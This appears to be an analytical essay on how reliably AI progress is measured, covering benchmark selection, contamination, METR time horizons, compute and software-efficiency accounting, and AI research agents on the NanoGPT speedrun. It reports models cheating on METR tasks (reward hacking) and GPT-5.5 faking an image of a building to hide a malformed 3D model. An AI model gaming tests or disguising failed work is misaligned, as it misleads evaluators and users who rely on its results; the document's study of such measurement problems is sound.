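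Developers also choose which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models in 2025. About 146 of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 in the announcement of only one model. With so many tests available, a developer can probably find some on which its new model looks good. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 used nine benchmarks, one of them internal. The blogger Zvi calls the charts "somewhat selected" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

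Such variety also has innocent reasons, because a company selling an image generator needs different tests from one selling a programming assistant. The practice has little direct effect on METR's trend, since METR chooses the tasks and runs the models itself.

### Old questions and new ones

A model may have seen a test's questions during training, a problem called contamination. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model gets 90% of the old ones right and 75% of the new ones, familiarity probably added about 15 points to its score on the old ones. To find out whether familiarity also affects the trend, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for successive models and see whether the gap grows.

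METR's private tasks allow a rough version of this check, although they aren't necessarily new. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on them is about seven hours instead of 12. Even if familiarity explained that whole gap, it would account for only three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months of progress at the recent pace, and the horizon had doubled more than 14 times since GPT-2. The private tasks may also be harder for other reasons, and one model's results aren't enough to tell whether the gap is growing.

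Keeping a test's questions secret may not stop developers from training for it, because they can train on similar questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the scores of the top five models were too close to tell apart reliably. By its measure, 29 had high or very high saturation. Keeping questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

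The result on secrecy is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four private benchmarks were saturated, which would make secrecy appear to have no effect.

Saturation also doesn't show that scores are inflated, because models that really had become better at everything would reach the top of public and private tests alike. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimisation against a fixed target helps explain why older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, but they accept that their data don't identify the cause. They also cite more direct evidence from OpenAI, which found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code repositories in training. Some of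 the test's automatic checks also rejected correct solutions, so scores could be too high or too low.

### Successes that do not count

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear cases of leading models trying to cheat on its tasks. METR says it now flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before it publishes a horizon. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed 53 tasks and removed 15, some because they were easy to cheat on.

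METR calculated different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is well over a year of progress at the current rate. METR had caught the cheating in these runs, and undetected cheating would be more serious.

Undetected cheating at the same rate across models would raise every model's measured horizon but leave the slope roughly unchanged. If stronger models cheat more, or hide it better, the measured slope will be too steep. Cheating on long tasks could distort the results most, because there are so few of these tasks that a handful of false successes can substantially raise a leading model's horizon.

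### Work that people grade

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to support conclusions about ordinary jobs. A computer scores them, they don't involve working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR had listed these differences itself. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

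Human judges are expensive, but they can grade work that a developer can't easily turn into an automatic training exercise. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compare each result with a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best system's share of acceptable results rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months.

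The success rate is still low, but it rose fast, with the odds of success increasing about 7.5-fold. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so a 7.5-fold rise corresponds to a little over three doublings. On METR's own trend line, the horizon would have doubled just over twice in the same time. The conversion is rough, because freelance projects may respond differently to improvements in ability. The starting figure also represents only six projects, and some of the later gain may come from software that let the models operate graphical programs. Still, there is no sign here that human-graded work improves more slowly.

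The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI system, but the system rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too highly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model was malformed. The centre's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges are still necessary.

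Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded six models on 11 tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper gives several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work, including that developers sometimes train them specifically to do well on a benchmark.

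A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. With so few tasks, some of that gap could be chance. Still, it suggests that two models with the same benchmark score can perform quite differently on work that nobody can grade automatically.

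Models also show some improvement on METR's open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show that models improved but not how quickly, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Minutes inside the companies

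The largest reported gap comes from companies' own use of AI. OpenAI has published its models' success rates on tasks of different lengths that its staff gave them, and Google has published a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates from these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from ECI scores were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

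Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on testers who are new to each project, and an expert who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR would count as ten hours could count as one hour inside OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or about two doublings each.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. A model whose chance of success on a task of t hours is 10 / (10 + t) has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two and a half hours. If 15% of requests are impossible or too vague to carry out, the model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops to about 38 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and found that the uncertainty in this adjustment didn't change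 the overall conclusions much.

Performance on real work could be far behind performance on METR's tasks and still improve at the same rate. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so real work would then be about a year and a half behind. Naam accepts that exponential growth would quickly close such gaps, so the case against the forecasts depends on the further finding that the gap is growing. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

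That is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only four months. METR's trend predicts about one doubling in that time, which a modest change in the mix of requests could hide. Employees may give a better model harder or vaguer work, which would make its progress look slower. They may also learn which jobs it does well, which would make its progress look faster. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, but fixed tasks are easier to train for. The best test would give old and new models the same sample of real requests and have people grade the results.

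If such a test showed slower improvement on real work, developers' efforts would be the likely explanation, but probably not the only one. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so checkable skills could improve faster even if developers cared equally about all skills, and those gains would still be real.

The slope on checkable software tasks is a reasonable basis for predicting performance on future tasks of that kind, but a much less certain guide to other work. Kwa and Cheng point out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that existing benchmarks leave out most of the skills these jobs require.

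## How much of the rise compute and better methods explain

Developers had more compute and staff every year, whichever skills they were trying to improve. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading companies two- to threefold. Growth accounting estimates how much of the rise in capability the extra compute would have produced by itself, and attributes the rest to better methods.

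### Two ways to raise a score

Capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Better methods let a developer reach the same score with less compute, which has the same effect as a bigger budget. Researchers therefore multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

capability = k × ln(effective compute) + constant

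The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the contributions of compute and software add up. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds ten points to a score. Over two years, companies increase their training compute 20-fold and find methods that need only a fifth as much compute for a given score. Effective compute then grows 100-fold, which adds 20 points, about 13 from compute and seven from software.

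Nobody can observe software efficiency directly, so Ho and colleagues inferred it from the data behind the ECI. They first estimated k, which sets how much extra compute raises the score when methods stay the same, from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation came in several sizes with a common training recipe, so score differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, on a scale where the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 0.56. They then subtracted compute's contribution from leading models' scores. The remainder rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

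The best scores rose by about 0.55 a year, so software would account for slightly more than half of the rise. The remaining 0.25 implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to its measured growth.

The sixfold figure is still very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold from LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold from LLaMA 3.1 alone. The second estimate is higher because extra compute raised scores less in the LLaMA 3.1 generation, and the method counts any gain that compute doesn't explain as software progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer a possible reason for the weaker effect of compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Meta trained every size of LLaMA 3.1 on the same text, so the extra compute went only into larger networks, which is probably not the best use of it. Across the three generations, Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement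 to 50-fold a year.

Other estimates don't narrow the range much. Whitfill and colleagues did a similar calculation using time horizons and got 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold and gives a best guess of tenfold. Some methods compare only a few models, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 244-million-fold a year.

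### Gains that grow with the budget

Even a tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to believe if it has to come from new inventions. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that the differences between the two models' designs can explain a gain that large.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions that could account for a previously estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. All the improvements together, including the switch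 to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain stayed below a factor of 100.

Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of networks of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the advantage would be 352-fold. In 2022 researchers corrected the rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger network and more data. This change also mattered more at large scale, and gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the three factors give a gain of about 3,400-fold, and the first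 two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

An invention of this kind can look like years of steady progress. Suppose a new design is ten times as efficient as the old one at today's budgets and 100 times as efficient at budgets 1,000 times larger. A company adopts it, then increases its budget 1,000-fold over six years. Without any further inventions, software efficiency rises another tenfold, or 47% a year, if measured against the old design, but doesn't rise at all if measured against the new one. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with real designs. The efficiency of one modern type of Transformer grows by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all if the baseline is a plainer Transformer.

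Some of the progress credited to software would therefore not have happened without bigger budgets. The amount is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues' largest network had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and they extended the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A modest error in either slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. They also tested nothing introduced after 2023, which leaves out reasoning models.

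### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues relied on other people's estimates of the effect of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured it directly. They chose a published model design and training text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using different combinations of design and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest design with the newest text was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, or 1.57-fold a year.

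Small models may benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones, which have room to learn from almost everything. The experiment also left out text written by paid experts or generated by AI, both of which companies now use heavily. Even so, it supports Beren Millidge's objection that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain. Data and methods can also be hard to separate. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge suggests that reinforcement learning began to work partly because models had already learned enough from their data to succeed at some of the exercises.

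By October 2026 the estimates still differed widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four of them, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than train one, and got a figure of about 2.5-fold a year.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | ECI scores of leading models | 6× | 1–50× |
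| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Designs and training rules, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | not given |
| Patel and Han | Small models and public text | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |

The narrow range in the last row covers only the statistical error of one small-scale experiment. Better estimates for the leading models would require knowing their training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as uncertain for models released since 2024.

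### Credit for whatever is left

More data of the same kind might not show how much of the rise comes from compute and how much from better methods, because compute, spending and staff all rose together. Suppose scores rise by ten points a year while compute grows tenfold every two years. The same scores would result if a tenfold increase in compute were worth 20 points and nothing else contributed, if it were worth ten points and better methods added five a year, or if it were worth nothing and better methods added all ten points a year.

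A regression can separate the effects of compute and better methods only by using models that are unusually large or small for their date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains why these models can give misleading results. A company with excellent methods may stop at a modest amount of data because it is already ahead. Its model then does surprisingly well for its size, so the regression underestimates the effect of scale and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

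The bias could be large. In experiments that held methods fixed, the exponent describing how errors fall with more data was about 0.37, but the regression behind the 22,000-fold estimate gave about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the regression would have overstated the growth rate of efficiency ninefold, and a gain of threefold a year would shrink to about 13% a year. Whitfill offers this only as a rough first estimate, and the bias could also go the other way if the companies with the best methods collect the most data.

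A regression can also overstate the role of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. In its data, the compute of the best model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that makes compute about four times as important as shared methods.

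But their comparison runs from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. The two models came out less than two years apart, so at fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown at most about 25-fold between them. With that figure, compute would be about 1.6 times as important as shared methods, much closer to the roughly even split Ho and colleagues found.

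Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same company, after allowing for compute and release date. A model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. That gap equals about two years of progress at sixfold a year. It could come from good engineering, luck or training aimed at the test. On a mathematics test the gap was 186-fold, and shared methods improved 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect some developers had targeted mathematics.

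Estimates of software efficiency can include all of this, as well as compute that nobody counted. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with 3% of the training compute, but the saving looks much smaller once the larger model's training is included.

### If compute grows more slowly

In the simplest accounting, slower growth in compute would not affect software progress. If compute and software each supplied half of the rise in capability, halving the growth of compute would slow the rise by only a quarter. Whitfill and colleagues expect a larger effect because they assume that software progress also requires compute.

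In their model, the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a power, γ. Software efficiency improves through experiments, and the growth of experimental compute determines how fast it improves. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. If λ/β is 1, close to one published estimate for OpenAI, each doubling of compute produces 0.9 doublings of the horizon. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice, so the horizon doubles 1.8 times, or once every 6.7 months. That is close to METR's original trend. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 13 months.

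The assumption about experiments is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. But that doesn't show that researchers couldn't have managed with less compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%. The main model also assumes that AI researchers couldn't speed up progress without more chips.

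Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and the horizon on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. A single slope fitted both families well (R² = 0.91), although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If they do level off, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays.

A forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests, because more of the growth needed to reach it comes after the slowdown begins.

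Progress has since been much faster than the model implies. The horizon has been doubling every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year. Under the model, that would require compute to grow almost ninefold a year, far more than the 3.3-fold growth in chips. The relation between compute and the horizon must have changed, perhaps because of reinforcement learning or training closer to METR's tasks. The best models can already do tasks that take a working week, and a working month is about two doublings further. At the latest pace, they would reach it in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Slower growth in compute could still delay later milestones.

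### The slope before and after ChatGPT

Companies put far more money into AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet METR's original trend has about the same slope before and after. It seems odd that a small research field and a global industry would improve their models at about the same rate.

Measured capability has risen steadily largely because returns to compute are logarithmic. Going from $1 million to $4 million of compute should add as many doublings of the horizon as going from $1 billion to $4 billion. The slope therefore depends on the percentage growth in compute, not on how much money companies spend. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and found roughly steady exponential growth, which suggests that the spending boom mostly continued an existing trend.

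Another possible answer is that companies hired many more researchers but ideas became harder to find, as happened with Moore's law. To keep the slope constant, the two changes would have to cancel almost exactly, which would be a coincidence. However, faster hiring might not have changed the slope visibly anyway. Estimates of OpenAI's staff growth range from 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, moving from the lower rate to the higher one makes the horizon grow only about 11% faster. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon's doubling time falls from 8.6 months to 7.8.

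The early part of the chart is too sparse to detect such a change, since it contains only a few models and GPT-2's measured horizon was two seconds. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have doubled 6.4 times between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The doubling time for those years would be about five months if GPT-2's true horizon had been half a second, and about ten months if it had been eight seconds.

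The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's newer suite, the doubling time is 196 days for 2019–2025 as a whole, according to Tadepalli, compared with 131 days since 2023. Progress before 2023 must therefore have been slower, at very roughly ten months per doubling, so the constant slope may partly come from the original tasks. The newer figures are consistent with the boom having sped up progress, but they can't separate its effect from that of reasoning models, which arrived during the same period.

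### What the spending leaves open

As with Moore's law, the growth in inputs shows that companies paid for the rise, but not how well researchers chose what to try. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing most improvements as small, around 1.2-fold, with some of about twofold and an occasional tenfold one. Six gains of 1.2-fold multiply to about threefold. A company might find those six with 60 carefully chosen experiments or 6,000 random ones, and its software efficiency would rise by the same amount either way. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how many experiments failed.

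The new rule for dividing a training budget looks more like the result of directed search than of keeping whatever won small trials. The old and new rules perform about equally well at small scale, so small trials would have given a company little reason to switch. Finding the mistake in the old rule took an expensive series of large training runs.

Finding better data may have taken less foresight. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. Someone still has to decide which data to compare, and we can't tell from spending figures how much a good choice saves over a random one.

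## Experiments comparing guided research with random trial

An experiment can measure that saving directly by giving a guided search and a random search the same options and budget, then comparing their best results. *Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection* (2026) describes such a test on kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics chips (GPUs) and can be configured in many ways. The best of 2,000 randomly chosen configurations fell short of the best available by 8.5% on average. When a rule of thumb about the hardware guided most of the choices, the shortfall was 0.9%. Random choice still left a shortfall of 7.1% after 3,000 trials.

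Random search does much better when good options are common. If 5% of the options are good enough, 60 random trials have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one. If only one option in 1,000 is good enough, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 trials.

### Baselines that caught up

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the network. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio compared hyperparameters found by random search with those experts had found through judgement and systematic trial. Random search did as well on four of seven datasets and better on one. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search was also competitive with leading methods of neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network itself.

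Some apparent progress has also disappeared when models were tuned equally. In 2017 Gábor Melis and two colleagues gave older and newer language models the same thorough automatic tuning, and the standard LSTM beat several designs that were supposed to improve on it. Some of the progress of those years was real, since the Transformer went on to beat the LSTM by a wide margin.

Scoring two methods by different procedures can have the same effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five game-playing methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five runs. A method called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's published score came from a procedure much like reporting the highest score reached during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER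 that way, it scored far higher than CURL.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examines language models that recommend hyperparameters for analysing tables of data. It attributes their apparent advantage to the good default settings they started with. The models' own suggestions added at most 0.4 percentage points. Ordinary search that started from the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then overtook the models.

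### Research agents against repeated sampling

In code evolution, a language model writes programs, a computer scores them, and the model then tries to improve on some of them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate systems of this kind with two simple baselines. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs separately, and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the prompt also includes a random selection of the model's earlier programs that ran successfully.

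| Task | Budget | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | Matched or beat the elaborate system on 4 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | Matched or beat it on 2 | Matched or beat it on 6 |
| Ten hard optimisation problems | 50 programs each | Beat it on 8 | Beat it on 8 |
| Designing agents for a mathematics contest | About 50 to 60 designs | About equal | Not tested |

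Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one run of the elaborate system on each mathematical problem, so some of those results may be due to luck. Still, the simple methods did well in every field, except for independent sampling on Kaggle.

This is poor evidence for undirected search, because both baselines draw on prior knowledge. In the mathematical tests, both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so even its first attempt is an informed guess. The experiment mainly tests whether an elaborate way of using feedback adds much to that knowledge.

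People's choices also mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where the goal was to lower a bound, all the methods had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

Feedback helps more when good solutions are rare. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), an open-weight model had to write a fast GPU kernel. On one machine, the best of 25,600 independent samples ran in 2,286 microseconds. A method that kept training the model on its own attempts produced a kernel that ran in 1,669 microseconds, close to the best human entry at 1,654. On easier kernel problems, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that repeated sampling worked better than training during the search. A single sample beat the reference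 program 53% of the time, so 16 samples almost always included a success, while training succeeded only 31% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each to improve the training of a small language model, and repeated every test three times. One method was a truly blind search, which chose 14 hyperparameters at random. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better, and all the methods started at about 0.991. Random search reached 0.9873 on average. The best classical method, which favours settings similar to those that have worked so far, reached 0.9768. Random search achieved about a quarter of the classical method's improvement. More than half of its trials failed because they ran out of memory, compared with 11% for the classical method.

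The classical method uses no knowledge of how language models work, but it is still directed search because it uses earlier results to choose the next trial. Several methods based on language models did worse than random search when they could change only the same 14 settings. Claude Opus 4.6, which could edit the whole program, reached 0.9770, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.6 and a classical method had the best average, 0.9739. General knowledge seems to help most when a separate method keeps careful track of the results.

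More elaborate agents can also have a modest advantage over plain ones. In *Épi*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their research agent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 30 tasks such as vehicle routing and production planning. With the same underlying model, their agent's total score was 5.4% higher than Codex's, at 64% of the model cost.

A smooth rise in the best score is weak evidence about any of these differences. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) fitted a simple curve to the best score so far in 3,003 experiments chosen by AI agents and got an R² of 0.93. When Li shuffled the experiments, the average R² was still 0.81. Li also reports that the agents' best score after 50 experiments was 0.985, against 0.965 for random choice. That margin needs confirmation, since Li built the system and the paper elsewhere gives 0.9245 as the best score of the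 whole project.

### How people sped up NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to METR (2026). That is a 33-fold speed-up, or an average of about 4% per record.

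METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them, and both said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and one worked. Another record came from a change to the learning rate that the contributor had found by accident. But there was also clear foresight, as one of the two usually looked for oddities in the trained model, formed a hypothesis about the cause and then ran experiments to test it.

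Researchers can have useful foresight even if most of their ideas fail. If one informed idea in 30 works, but only one random edit in 3,000 would, foresight makes each trial 100 times as likely to succeed. The speedrun's history doesn't show how often random edits would work, because nobody entered any as a control.

The contest gives a rough idea of how much work steady progress takes. METR estimates that people spent about 1,650 hours on it, and that since early 2025 each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. That cost stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Earlier improvements cost far less, about $200 for each 1%, because contributors mostly borrowed known techniques. The hours are uncertain because METR based many of them on a language model's estimates and left out most of the earlier research contributors drew on.

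### How agents did on the same contest

METR used these costs to define an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the human does better on larger ones. METR ran six models, each for up to five days and $10,000, starting from the 78th record.

When METR repeated the measurements, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made a real gain of about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had made a gain of about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was entirely noise. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%.

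The horizons depend heavily on that estimate. If people needed $10,000 for each 1% instead of $2,500, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400. The horizons' order of magnitude is therefore less certain than the finding that the models' gains were small.

Much of the agents' work was close to undirected search. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though about 70% of the ideas were good enough to adopt. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where the program was losing time.

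The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers all three in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The company, which builds tools for training AI, ran 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Claude Opus 4.8 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%.

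The newest models are clearly better at this work, but the results aren't comparable with METR's. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, so they could gain a lot by rediscovering techniques people already knew. For most models, the company also started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one, so the published results are better than those of a typical run.

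None of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and almost all of them found the same useful ideas. The strongest ones tested those ideas better. They repeated borderline experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping, and returned to earlier failures after the rest of the program had changed. This is directed search, guided more by careful measurement than by original ideas.

An earlier experiment separated the two more sharply. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with occasional human intervention. Claude tuned and combined published ideas to reach 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990 steps. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the starting program.

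### Mistaking noise for progress

Agents can learn from their experiments only if they interpret the results correctly. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 agent runs, some of them from the NanoGPT speedrun. Of the speedrun results that agents took as improvements, only 16% truly beat the run's previous best. In a set of chip-design tasks, the figure was 29%.

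The 16% figure probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because a change can improve on the version an agent was editing without beating the run's best result. The agents' judgements on the speedrun were also somewhat informative, since only 1% of the results they dismissed were real records. But on the chip tasks, results that agents called improvements were no more likely to be records than those they didn't comment on.

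Figures like these are unsurprising when real improvements are rare and measurements are noisy. Suppose five of 100 changes really help and a test detects four of them. If noise makes 19 of the other 95 look helpful, only four of the 23 apparent successes (17%) are real. On the speedrun, training the same program twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' edits did.

The mistakes then affect later research. Shi and colleagues found that 60% of the speedrun experiments that followed up an earlier one built on a success that wasn't real. Such an agent has reasons for everything it tries, but it is partly following noise, so its search may be little better than random.

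One remedy is to ignore small gains, as Huang and colleagues did by setting a minimum improvement before each investigation. Another is to repeat the test. Averaging eight runs makes the random error about 2.8 times smaller but requires eight times as much computation, which is practical when training takes two minutes.

### Is blind search too expensive at the frontier?

Training a leading AI model takes much longer and costs far more than these small experiments. A common-sense argument is that companies can't afford to train such models at random, so their steady progress must come from directed search. If that argument is right, the experiments greatly understate the importance of foresight in frontier research.

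The argument is sound for full-scale trials. *LLMZero* (2026) tested ways of choosing settings for reinforcement learning and gave random search only eight complete training runs. Eight random trials have a 34% chance of including one of the best 5% of options, and a less than 1% chance of including one of the best 0.1%.

But companies don't have to search at full scale. METR expects that checking improvements to post-training and to running finished models will take little compute, and notes that developers can test pre-training changes on small models. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Prime Intellect's 10,000 small runs used about 14,000 GPU-hours, an average of 1.4 GPU-hours each.

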